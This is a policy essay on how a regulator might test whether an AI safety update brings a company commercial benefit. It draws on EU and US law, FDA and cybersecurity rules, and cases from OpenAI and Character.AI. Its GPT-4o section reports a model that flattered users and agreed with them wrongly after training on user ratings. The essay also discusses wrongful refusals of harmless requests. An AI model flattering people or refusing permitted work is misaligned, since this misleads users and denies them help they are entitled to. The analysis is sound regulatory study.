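# Verifying That a Protective Change to an AI System Brings No Commercial Benefit

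## What "no commercial benefit" means and which rules could turn on it

A protective change to an AI system is one that its maker presents as a way to reduce harm. Examples include a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons and a rule that stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Regulators who review AI systems have to decide how much review such changes need. One option is a carve-out, which exempts a class of changes from review or gives them lighter treatment. To prevent abuse, a regulator could limit the carve-out to protective changes that bring the company no commercial benefit, meaning no rise in usage, revenue or market power. Someone would then have to verify that claim, which is less clear than it sounds.

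The main argument for a carve-out is speed, because users stay exposed to a known fault while its fix waits for review. A company that must pay for a new assessment with every fix also has a reason to leave small faults alone. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, warns that companies may stop improving their systems for fear of new compliance duties if regulators read the EU's rules on modified systems too broadly. Apple and Microsoft, which would gain from a narrow reading, are among the CERRE members that supported the series, but the incentive is plausible regardless. Lawyers will also advise against fixing a fault if the fix counts as an admission that the earlier version was defective. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for companies that build such models, addresses the same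 problem for incident reports by having signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Medical device and cybersecurity regulators already apply lighter requirements to some repairs.

The argument for adding a commercial condition is that if safety changes face lighter requirements, companies will label ordinary product upgrades as safety changes. The company also writes the description of the change. EU law already relies on the company's own description in a related area. Under a recital of the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the EU's AI Act, whether an AI system has a "safety function" depends on its intended purpose as determined by the provider (text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database). Revenue is a rough check on such descriptions, because if sales jump after a safety patch, the patch may well have contained something else.

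However, a safety regulator has no obvious reason to object when a company profits from a safer product. It should worry about unreviewed features that are released with the protection and carry their own risks. It may also worry about the company's head start over rivals who sent the same upgrade through full review. A commercial condition is useful only to the extent that it catches these two problems.

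### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot that earns $10 million a month. After a newspaper reports that the chatbot mishandled a conversation with a distressed teenager, the company ships an update with three parts. A classifier, a small model that sorts messages into categories, detects signs of distress and prompts the chatbot to offer a helpline. An age check at sign-up keeps children out. The third part is a warmer tone, which the growth team had wanted for months because testers chatted longer when the chatbot used it. The company calls all of this a safety update.

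Suppose also that everyone knows the exact effects, which in practice nobody does. The classifier brings in $40,000 a month from parents and schools who now subscribe, and costs $60,000 a month to run. The age check loses $150,000 a month in abandoned sign-ups and costs another $60,000. The warmer tone earns $200,000 a month and costs nothing. Revenue rises by $90,000 a month, or 0.9%, but costs rise by $120,000, so the company is $30,000 a month worse off.

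Did the update bring a commercial benefit? The answer depends on which of five readings the regulator has in mind.

| Reading of "no commercial benefit" | Classifier alone | Whole update |
|---|---|---|
| No commercial motive | Passes, if reputation does not count as a motive | Fails: the growth team wanted the tone |
| No gross gain in usage or revenue | Fails: up $40,000 | Fails: up $90,000 |
| No net gain after costs | Passes: down $20,000 | Passes: down $30,000 |
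| No gain above a margin (here 1% of revenue) | Passes: 0.4% | Passes: 0.9% |
| No gain except the safety-derived kind | Passes | Fails: the tone earns $200,000 |

The reading closest to ordinary speech is that the company had no commercial motive for the change. But the company built the classifier after a damaging newspaper story, and protecting a reputation is a commercial motive. Almost nothing a company does would pass a strict version of this test, so a workable rule would have to depend on the company's main motive, or on whether it would have made the change without any hope of gain. A regulator can also learn little about effects from motive, because a company can make a large gain it didn't intend or fail to make one it planned.

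A test of gross gain measures only whether usage or revenue went up. The regulator would have to say which, because the two can move in different directions. For example, the age check cuts the number of users, while the warmer tone raises the time each one spends. A larger problem is that the classifier, the most plainly protective part of the update, fails this test because some customers like it. The age check passes easily because it drives customers away, so a rule based on this test would reward protections that users dislike.

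The problem gets worse if the regulator makes the proper comparison, between actual revenue and what revenue would have been without the change. Say the newspaper story would have cost the company 3% of its revenue, and the classifier prevents that loss. Revenue stays flat, but the company earns $300,000 a month more than it would have without the classifier. On this reading, repairs to the most notorious faults would fail the test by the widest margins. The signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by contrast, recognise that better safety methods address a risk while preserving useful capabilities, such as by reducing biosecurity risks without unduly harming biomedical uses. Companies that follow this approach will tend to produce dual-benefit changes, which reduce harm and also help the maker commercially.

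If the test subtracts costs, the classifier passes, but so does the whole update, because the losses from the age check offset the earnings from the tone. The tone adds $230,000 a month, so the company has used an unpopular protection to get a pure growth feature past the regulator. A net test also invites argument about which costs count. The company decides how to allocate its engineers' salaries and computing bills, and with some effort it could make many profitable updates appear to lose money.

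Some margin is unavoidable in practice because a measured change in revenue is never exactly zero. The regulator sets in advance the largest gain it will treat as none. US tax law has a 5% tolerance of this kind, and at 5% the chatbot company could ship unreviewed growth features worth half a million dollars a month. Even at 1%, ten updates that each add 0.9% would together add more than 9%. CERRE suggests periodically reassessing the whole series of updates to address a similar problem in EU law, where many small updates could add up to a large one. That would work here too, though it would require more paperwork. A margin limits the size of a gain but doesn't identify its source, so it works better as an addition to another test than on its own.

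The remaining reading does turn on where the gain came from. A safety-derived gain is one that arises because the system is safer, like the $40,000 from parents and schools. A separate gain comes from something the company shipped with the protection and could have left out, like the $200,000 from the warmer tone. If the rule forbids only separate gains, the classifier passes, the whole update fails, and the company has an easy cure: it sends the tone through ordinary review and ships the rest at once. This fits the reasons for having a condition better than the alternatives do. (Motive sorts the two cases the same way in the example, but only because the growth team's wishes are known.)

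It is also the hardest reading to apply. The company could reply that distressed people are more likely to call a helpline when a kind-sounding chatbot suggests it. If that is true, the tone is partly protective, and part of the $200,000 is safety-derived. One could test this by bringing back the old tone and checking whether fewer people call the helpline, though a small drop would leave room for dispute. The age check raises a different difficulty, because once the company knows which users are adults, it can sell them features it would not offer to children. The check is protective, but those sales are a separate gain, since the company could have kept children out without selling anything new.

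### The AI Act's test for modified systems

The EU's AI Act contains the best-developed rule on which changes to an AI system require a new review. The rule applies to high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The provider of such a system, usually its developer, must first show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. If the provider or anyone else later makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment.

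Point 23 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a substantial modification as a change after the system has gone on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Under *Article 43*, as worded before the Digital Omnibus amended it, changes to a system that goes on learning after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

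This test does not consider usage, revenue or protective intent. CERRE describes the definition as neutral about the direction of a change, so even a change that takes a system out of the high-risk class might be a substantial modification. CERRE's list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes new settings for input and output filters, replacement guardrails and different safety thresholds. A provider that improves a filter may therefore need a new assessment, unless it planned the improvement in advance. The Blue Guide, which is older EU product guidance, is less strict. CERRE explains that under the guide, software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and a modification is substantial only if the nature of the hazard has changed or the risk has increased.

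Marketing does matter under the Act, because a system's "intended purpose" includes what the provider writes in promotional and sales material. If a company advertised its warmer chatbot as a counsellor, the advertisement would be evidence of a new purpose. The legal question would still be what the product is for, regardless of its earnings.

The test would probably not apply to the invented chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot is not on the high-risk list. Emotion recognition is on the list, but the legal definition covers only inferences from biometric data such as facial images, and this classifier infers emotions from text. CERRE also points out that general-purpose systems usually have no first conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare a modified version with.

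For the underlying models, the Code of Practice comes closer to a protective exemption. Companies that sign it run lighter evaluations at chosen points in a model's life and need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. They should also publish summaries of their safety work where that helps reduce risks, but according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt, with no commercial condition.

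Much of the EU regime is unfinished. The high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *Article 96* requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission promised a range of guidance during 2026 in its *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), but in June CERRE was still giving advice on guidelines that had not yet been issued.

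Researchers have proposed tests for modified general-purpose models. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) combines a threshold for computing power with a search for new or increased risks. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025, for the Commission's science service) relies on changes in behaviour. A regulator could use either test to check whether a "safety update" changed more than its label suggests, but neither was designed to detect a commercial gain.

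### American state laws and proposals for review before release

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, which both laws define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" version of such a model. Large developers must also explain in their safety frameworks how they determine that a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure, so they initially set the test themselves. Both laws use revenue only to decide which companies carry the heavier duties, which apply to those with more than $500 million a year.

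Publishing a report is a light burden, so an exemption from that duty would be worth little. An exemption from review before release would be worth more. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares several American proposals from June 2026. The White House issued an executive order based on voluntary review. OpenAI proposed mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, but the evaluators could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

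*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published two months later by the advocacy group ARI, went further in some respects. It proposed that government examiners test models and inspect each large developer's safety practices, and that officials be able to halt a dangerous release for 72 hours before having to ask a court for more time. ARI would also halt development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. Under a rule like that, a company with an urgent repair might have to wait for permission, so a fast route for protective changes would be valuable to both honest and dishonest applicants. ARI reports that the federal government was already holding back releases in August 2026, on criteria it had not specified.

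As the sources above describe them, none of these laws and proposals treats a change more lightly on the condition that it brings no commercial benefit. Some less prominent bill may do so. For now, the condition is a design question for future regulators rather than a rule in force.

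## How safety changes to AI systems gain or lose users and revenue

Documented safety changes to AI systems have not consistently made or lost money, though the data on most of them is weak. A regulator therefore can't treat every gain as a sign that the company added something else to the update, and some protective changes may pass even the stricter readings of "no commercial benefit".

### The routes from a safety change to money

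For a company that sells a chatbot to the public, monthly profit is roughly:

profit = users × revenue per user − running costs − legal costs

A safety change can move any of these terms, in either direction. (It can also improve the company's reputation or draw customers from rivals, but those effects are slower and need other kinds of evidence.)

Safety changes probably gain users and revenue most often by improving answers. A model that invents fewer facts is safer to rely on for medical questions, and it is also a better product. People who get good answers come back, and some start paying.

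Reducing wrongful refusals also helps a company keep users. A wrongful refusal happens when a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is lethal, so she tries a competitor. A filter that better distinguishes her from a poisoner lets the company keep her as a customer without helping the poisoner.

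Both of these work through retention, the share of users who stay from one month to the next. If a share r stays each month, the average user stays for 1/(1 − r) months, which is 10 months at 90% and about 11.1 months at 91%. Raising retention from 90% to 91% therefore adds about 11% to what the company can expect to earn from each new user, if nothing else changes.

Protections can also open new markets, as in the invented example. Schools may pay for a chatbot because it is safer, which is a safety-derived gain. An age check lets the company sell content to adults while keeping it from children, which is a separate gain.

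Safety changes can also lower costs. A short refusal takes less computing than a long answer, and a user on a free or flat-price plan is cheaper to serve if they chat less. Fewer injuries should also mean fewer lawsuits. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had told investors that these suits were among the top risks to its business, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

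Safety changes mostly lose users and revenue in the same few ways. Refusals send people elsewhere, including some with harmless requests. Identity checks take effort, so some people give up. Age limits exclude some customers. A chatbot that flatters people less gives some of them less reason to return. Safety systems also take computing power. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points but increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic has since reported a version that needs much less computing, so the overhead measured at launch may later fall.

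### Training on human preferences

InstructGPT, an older family of OpenAI models, is an early case in which safety and commercial value improved together. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how researchers trained these models from GPT-3, which could continue a text plausibly but often failed to do what the user wanted. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its predictions as a reward for training GPT-3.

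Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which was the same size, about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model more than 100 times smaller than GPT-3. The safety results were less consistent. On tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did no better on tests of social bias.

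These figures are ratings by paid contractors, not sales. But a model's running cost grows roughly with its size, so a company that could replace the large model with the small one would save most of its computing bill.

This gain is hard to classify. Some customers would pay for a model that makes things up less often, and that part of the gain is safety-derived. But the model probably appealed to customers mostly because it did what they asked, which few would call a safety feature. OpenAI could not easily have left that part out, because it used the same rankings to train both behaviors. A rule that forbids only separate gains would need to address cases like this.

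OpenAI claims that a training method it calls safe completions improved both safety and helpfulness. Older safety training taught a model to answer in full or refuse, depending on whether the request looked harmful. This works badly when the same question could come from a hobbyist or an arsonist. The newer training is based on the answer instead, and rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. The model may then explain in general how fireworks burn but leave out the details an arsonist would need. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) compared models trained in the two ways and found that the newer ones were safer, especially on ambiguous requests, and also more helpful. Their remaining failures were less severe.

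Any gain from this comes from the design of the protection itself, not an added feature, so it is close to safety-derived. However, OpenAI made the comparison itself and measured the quality of answers, not whether users stayed longer or paid more. The reception of GPT-5, which used the method, shows how much answer quality can differ from users' willingness to stay or pay.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

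In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users in a randomised experiment. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily, four employees said.

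HH was also sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to the combination of several changes in the update, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

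Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It released the update anyway because the users in the experiment seemed to like it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Complaints started at once, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore an earlier version.

The protective change here was the rollback, not HH itself, which OpenAI never presented as a safety update. By OpenAI's own measure, the rollback sacrificed some return visits, because users came back more often with HH. Neither OpenAI nor the employees said how much more often, so the size of the loss is unknown. The loss may also have been only short-term. The most vocal users hated HH, and a brief experiment could easily detect users' enjoyment of flattery but miss the irritation that follows.

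The rollback also only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered too sycophantic as well. The company didn't want to go back further because the March version had improved at maths, science and coding, so even the emergency fix involved a trade-off between protection and product quality.

Training away the flattery is harder than removing an update. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that a company might only teach a model not to flatter people when the flattery would be obvious (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). With a fix like that, users could keep visiting daily and much of the harm could remain.

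### The safer model and the growth memo

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four people with access to the company's internal messages, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so 5% would be at least ten million people.

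The memo is weak evidence because it records a manager's judgement, not a measured loss. GPT-5 also differed from the older model in many ways besides its tone, and rivals were improving at the same time. But the executive in charge of the product clearly didn't think GPT-5's greater safety was attracting users, and OpenAI had used its more helpful style of safety training in that model.

The company's own estimates suggest why a change like this can lose users. From a sample of conversations, it estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that another 0.15% showed possible heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The people with the most to gain from a cooler tone were therefore a tiny share of those who got it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*, Altman said in a post that October that restrictions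 meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users who had none. OpenAI then let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

That choice resembles the warmer tone in the invented example, and any users it won back would be a separate gain.

Usage after a safety change may also help show whether the change protects users. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and it may exist because lonely people chat more. But if heavy use causes some of the harm, an effective protection should reduce usage among the heaviest users, and a safety update that makes them stay longer has probably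 failed.

### Age prediction and adult content

OpenAI's age-prediction system estimates whether a user is over 18. According to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's help page, the system uses the topics a person discusses, their hours and frequency of use, and the age of their account. It may classify a user as a teenager even if they gave an adult date of birth. Adults misclassified as teenagers can have the restrictions lifted by sending a live selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona.

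OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT would use the under-18 version whenever it could not confidently confirm a user's age, a sensible precaution for children that would annoy adults. The Next Web reported an error rate of about 10% in internal tests, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* gives the rate as 12%.

Suppose one user in ten is a minor and the system misclassifies 10% of minors and 10% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, it would restrict 90 minors and miss 10, but it would also restrict 90 adults. Half the people in the teen version would be adults, each of whom must prove their age, put up with the restrictions or leave. The real figures will differ, but as long as adults greatly outnumber minors, a modest error rate will put many paying customers in the teen version.

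In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, with age checks to keep children out. QOSHE's *OpenAI’s delayed ‘adult mode’ underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (March 2026) observed that separating adults from minors could help OpenAI with its legal and revenue problems. Lower legal costs would be a gain from the safety change, separate from any income from erotica.

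OpenAI's adult mode has not yet brought in any income. The company planned it for December 2025, moved it to early 2026 and shelved it indefinitely in March, according to a *Financial Times* report that The Next Web summarised. Advisers had warned about unhealthy emotional attachment. Engineers who trained models on sexual material found that the models also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

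By late 2026, OpenAI was running the protective half of the plan but not the commercial half. It has not published how many users age prediction gained or lost, but the known direct effects all suggest a loss.

A regulator would have trouble deciding when to judge the commercial benefit here. If it had relied on the company's announcements in late 2025, it would have counted a large benefit that never came. A judgement based on revenue now would go out of date the day OpenAI launched an adult mode. As with the warmer tone, the simplest answer is to send the adult mode through ordinary review whenever it appears.

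### Teen versions

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. It now places people in this version automatically if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age in that range. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a mix of features. Some should reduce use, such as reminders to take a break and "quiet hours" that parents can set. Others limit sexual content, romantic language and emotional dependence. The launch also included quizzes, interactive diagrams and scheduled hours for a study mode that takes pupils through a problem step by step.

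OpenAI could have left out the quizzes and diagrams and kept the protections, so any users they attract are a separate gain. A parent who lets a child use ChatGPT because of the safety alerts would be a gain from the protections. The homework reminders are harder to classify because they steer pupils who want a quick answer towards the study mode, which may put off the pupils but please their parents. OpenAI's announcement contains no usage or revenue figures, so it doesn't show the size of any of these effects.

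There are also doubts about the protection itself. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, the group Fowler writes for, which used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. In one test, an adult posing as a 13-year-old talked about self-harm for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent, and no alert went out. Longer conversations, of up to an hour, produced no alerts either. Some guardrails worked, but ChatGPT still did children's homework. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's safety and wants the product closed to minors until OpenAI fixes it, so it isn't a neutral judge, though others could repeat its tests.

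A guardrail meant to stop pupils from using an AI system to do their homework drives few of them away if it fails. It would pass a purely commercial check, and might even show a smaller loss than if it had worked. Any regulator who grants relief for protective changes therefore has to test whether they work separately from their effect on users and revenue.

### The ban on minors' chats at Character.AI

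Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, went further in October 2025. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was also launching an age-checking system and building other activities for teenagers, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

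Before the ban, Character AI had introduced tools for parents, limits on romantic conversations and notices about time spent. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that these protections had lost it much of its under-18 user base and that he expected more users to leave after the ban, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. This is the most direct statement in any of these cases that protections drove users away, but it is only an executive's account, and he had some reason to emphasize the losses.

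Before the ban, the app had about 20 million monthly users, around 10% of them under 18, and was reportedly on track for $50 million in annual revenue (eWeek, *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*). That is roughly 21 cents per user per month. If all two million minors had left and each had brought in the average amount, the company would have lost roughly $420,000 a month. Teenagers probably bring in less than adults, which would make the loss smaller, but children lie about their age, so there may have been more of them. State attorneys general later counted 2.1 million accounts in the US alone whose owners had said they were under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*), though some of those accounts may have been inactive.

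Figures from after the ban are available because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and its new chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn account of the business. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) sets out that account in detail.

| | Around the time of the ban | In the bankruptcy filing |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | About 20 million | About 12 million |
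| Monthly revenue | About $4.2 million (reported annual rate, divided by 12) | $5.3 million (August 2026) |
| Revenue per user per month | About 21 cents | About 44 cents |

The figures suggest that the ban sharply reduced usage and helped revenue, but they don't reliably establish either effect. The drop of eight million users is about four times the number of minors in the earlier estimate, so departing minors could explain only part of it. The two user counts may also use different definitions of a user, and Rijo notes that the filing doesn't say whether the later count dates from before or after the ban.

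Character.AI's revenue also changed for reasons other than its ban on minors. The company began showing advertisements in mid-2025, and its monthly advertising income grew from about $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026, perhaps helped by a new deal with an advertising company in March. Adams credited the growth in subscriptions to marketing and other efforts. Changes of that size would hide any loss of $420,000 a month. Users were also complaining about advertisements, usage limits, guardrails and a smaller choice of models at the same time, according to 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*. The advertising income is a separate gain, because the company could have banned minors without selling advertisements.

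Losing users may also have saved the company money. Its operating loss was $8–9 million a month on revenue of $5.3 million, so its costs were about $13–14 million. Computing made up 45% of costs. If that share held in August, computing cost at least $6 million a month, or about 50 cents per user, which is more than the 44 cents of revenue each user brought in on average. Minors who chatted for hours without paying would have cost even more to serve. A ban that removed them could therefore count as a commercial benefit under a test of net gain, even though it reduced both usage and revenue.

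The bankruptcy doesn't show that the ban ruined the company. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's own announcement, cites legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) cites lawsuits by families who said their children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the app. If the company had protected minors earlier, it might have avoided some of those suits and kept its investors. That would have been a commercial gain from safety, possibly larger than any loss from teenage users leaving, but nobody can now measure it.

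### Why neither a gain nor a loss can be the default

Presuming that protective changes lose money, or that they make money, and requiring the company or its critics to prove otherwise might save a regulator effort, but either presumption would cause problems. If the regulator presumed a loss, any change labeled "safety" would pass the commercial check, and the study features in ChatGPT for Teens would pass along with the protections. If it presumed a gain, Character.AI would have had to prove a loss before it could cut off minors quickly, while it was also adding advertisements and could hardly have isolated the effect of the cutoff.

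Knowing a change's type doesn't help much to predict whether it will gain or lose users and revenue. Training on people's ratings made InstructGPT more truthful and GPT-4o more sycophantic, and raters or users liked the result both times. Even a single change can be a commercial gain or a loss depending on whether one counts users, revenue or profit.

The regulator would have to look at each change separately, with better evidence than any of these companies has published. OpenAI had some such evidence because it had compared HH with other versions on real users before launch. It knew how much more often HH's users came back, but that figure is still not public.

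## Isolating the protective part of an update

Before anyone measures usage or revenue, a regulator can examine the update itself to check whether the company could separate the protection from the rest of the release, and whether the protection has any other effect. In the invented example, this would reveal the warmer tone without sales data. The company can also do most of the work before launch, so users don't have to wait months for a market study before getting a repair. Regulators of medical devices and connected products already have tests of this kind.

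### The FDA's questions about software changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including their software. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the maker later plans a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in what the device is for, it needs a new 510(k) and can't sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. For other changes, the maker records its reasoning and goes ahead. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is nonbinding guidance, lists questions for makers to work through.

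In Question 1, the FDA asks whether the maker is making the change "solely to strengthen cybersecurity" and whether the change has no other impact on the software or device. A patch meant only to improve security therefore still fails if it also slows down an alarm. If the change meets both conditions, the maker probably needs no new clearance, but the FDA still expects the maker to confirm by analysis or testing that the device remains safe and effective.

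In one of the FDA's examples, a maker encrypts a device's configuration file, requires a passcode from remote users and adds a timeout for them. The FDA counts this as a change with no "other impact", although remote users would surely notice it. The FDA therefore seems to mean effects on what the device does, not on how convenient it is to log in. The maker concludes from its own analysis that nothing else changed. The FDA doesn't check that analysis beforehand, but the maker must keep records, which an investigator can ask for later.

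A maker that discovers an incidental effect doesn't automatically need clearance. It moves on to the remaining questions:

- Question 2: Does the change only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, the maker probably needs no new clearance.
- Question 3: Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker probably needs clearance.
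- Question 4: Could the change significantly affect the device's clinical functions or performance? Here too, a yes probably means a new 510(k).

The answer to Question 2 depends heavily on what the maker originally specified. In the FDA's example, a laboratory analyser merges new records with old ones. If the cause is a coding error, the maker can repair the code and ship it, but if the cause is a badly worded requirement and the repair involves a new database and a new specification, the maker has to go on to Question 3. This test would be hard to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has written a specification for most of what a chatbot does. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update, because it restored a version that people had already used.

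Under the same guidance, however, a change will probably need a new 510(k) if the maker intends it to improve safety significantly, for instance by reducing a known risk or responding to reports of harm. The FDA counts significant improvements as well as significant harms. This seems inconsistent with Question 1, since a security patch also reduces a known risk. The likely explanation is that a pure security patch leaves the device's medical functions unchanged, whereas a major safety improvement usually alters them, and patients may come to depend on the improvement. In any case, the FDA gives no general exemption for protective changes.

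In one of its examples, a surgical robot halts when two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The maker widens this limit to reduce false alarms, and its analysis finds the wider limit safe. The FDA would still require a new 510(k), because the maker has changed a safeguard against serious injury. An AI company that makes a filter less sensitive to reduce wrongful refusals is doing much the same thing. The company could sincerely call the result a better safety system, and the change could also win back customers.

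When an update bundles several changes, the maker assesses each one separately and then all of them together. If only one needs clearance, the maker can ship the others immediately, provided they work independently of it. It then describes them in the submission for the change that needs clearance. The hypothetical chatbot company could handle its warmer tone the same way.

The maker also has to compare each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, rather than with the previous version, so a long series of changes can't escape review just because each one was small. The same approach would help with the ten updates that each add 0.9% to revenue.

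### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected hardware and software, from baby monitors to operating systems. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The law covers apps that people install but generally not web applications used only through a browser, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) by Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm. It could therefore apply to a chatbot's phone app but not its website.

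Like the AI Act, this law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but it covers protective changes in more detail. Under recital 39, part of the law's explanatory introduction, a security update that reduces risk and doesn't change the product's intended purpose is not a substantial modification. The maker may even alter functions or performance "for the sole purpose of decreasing the level of cybersecurity risk". This is more lenient than the FDA's Question 1, because a side effect on how the product works doesn't by itself disqualify the update from the exemption.

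Some ordinary features are exempt too, such as a new language in the menus. A feature that changes the product's functions and increases the risk needs a new assessment. Under Recital 39, this applies whether the feature ships alone or with a security update, so a maker cannot avoid the assessment by attaching the feature to a patch.

The European Union also requires makers to ship security updates separately from functionality updates where technically feasible, so that people don't have to accept new features to stay secure. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that is not an official position, gives three examples. In the first, a smart-home device checks security certificates incorrectly, and the maker should ship the repair alone. In the second, a PDF reader has a flaw in the component that interprets files, and the safer, stricter replacement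 rejects some files that used to open. The maker can't separate the protection from the loss of function, so it may ship both. In the third, the maker repairs a vulnerable interface by disabling it, so the repair is itself a change in function.

The same reasoning distinguishes a separate gain from one that comes from the protection itself. If the stricter PDF reader sold better because customers trusted it, the maker could not have shipped the protection without that gain. If the same release had also added a tool for signing documents, the maker could have shipped the protection without the tool. A company can exploit the term "technically feasible" by building a feature and a filter as one component and then saying that nobody can separate them. A regulator should therefore ask whether separation was feasible when the company designed the update, not only after it was finished.

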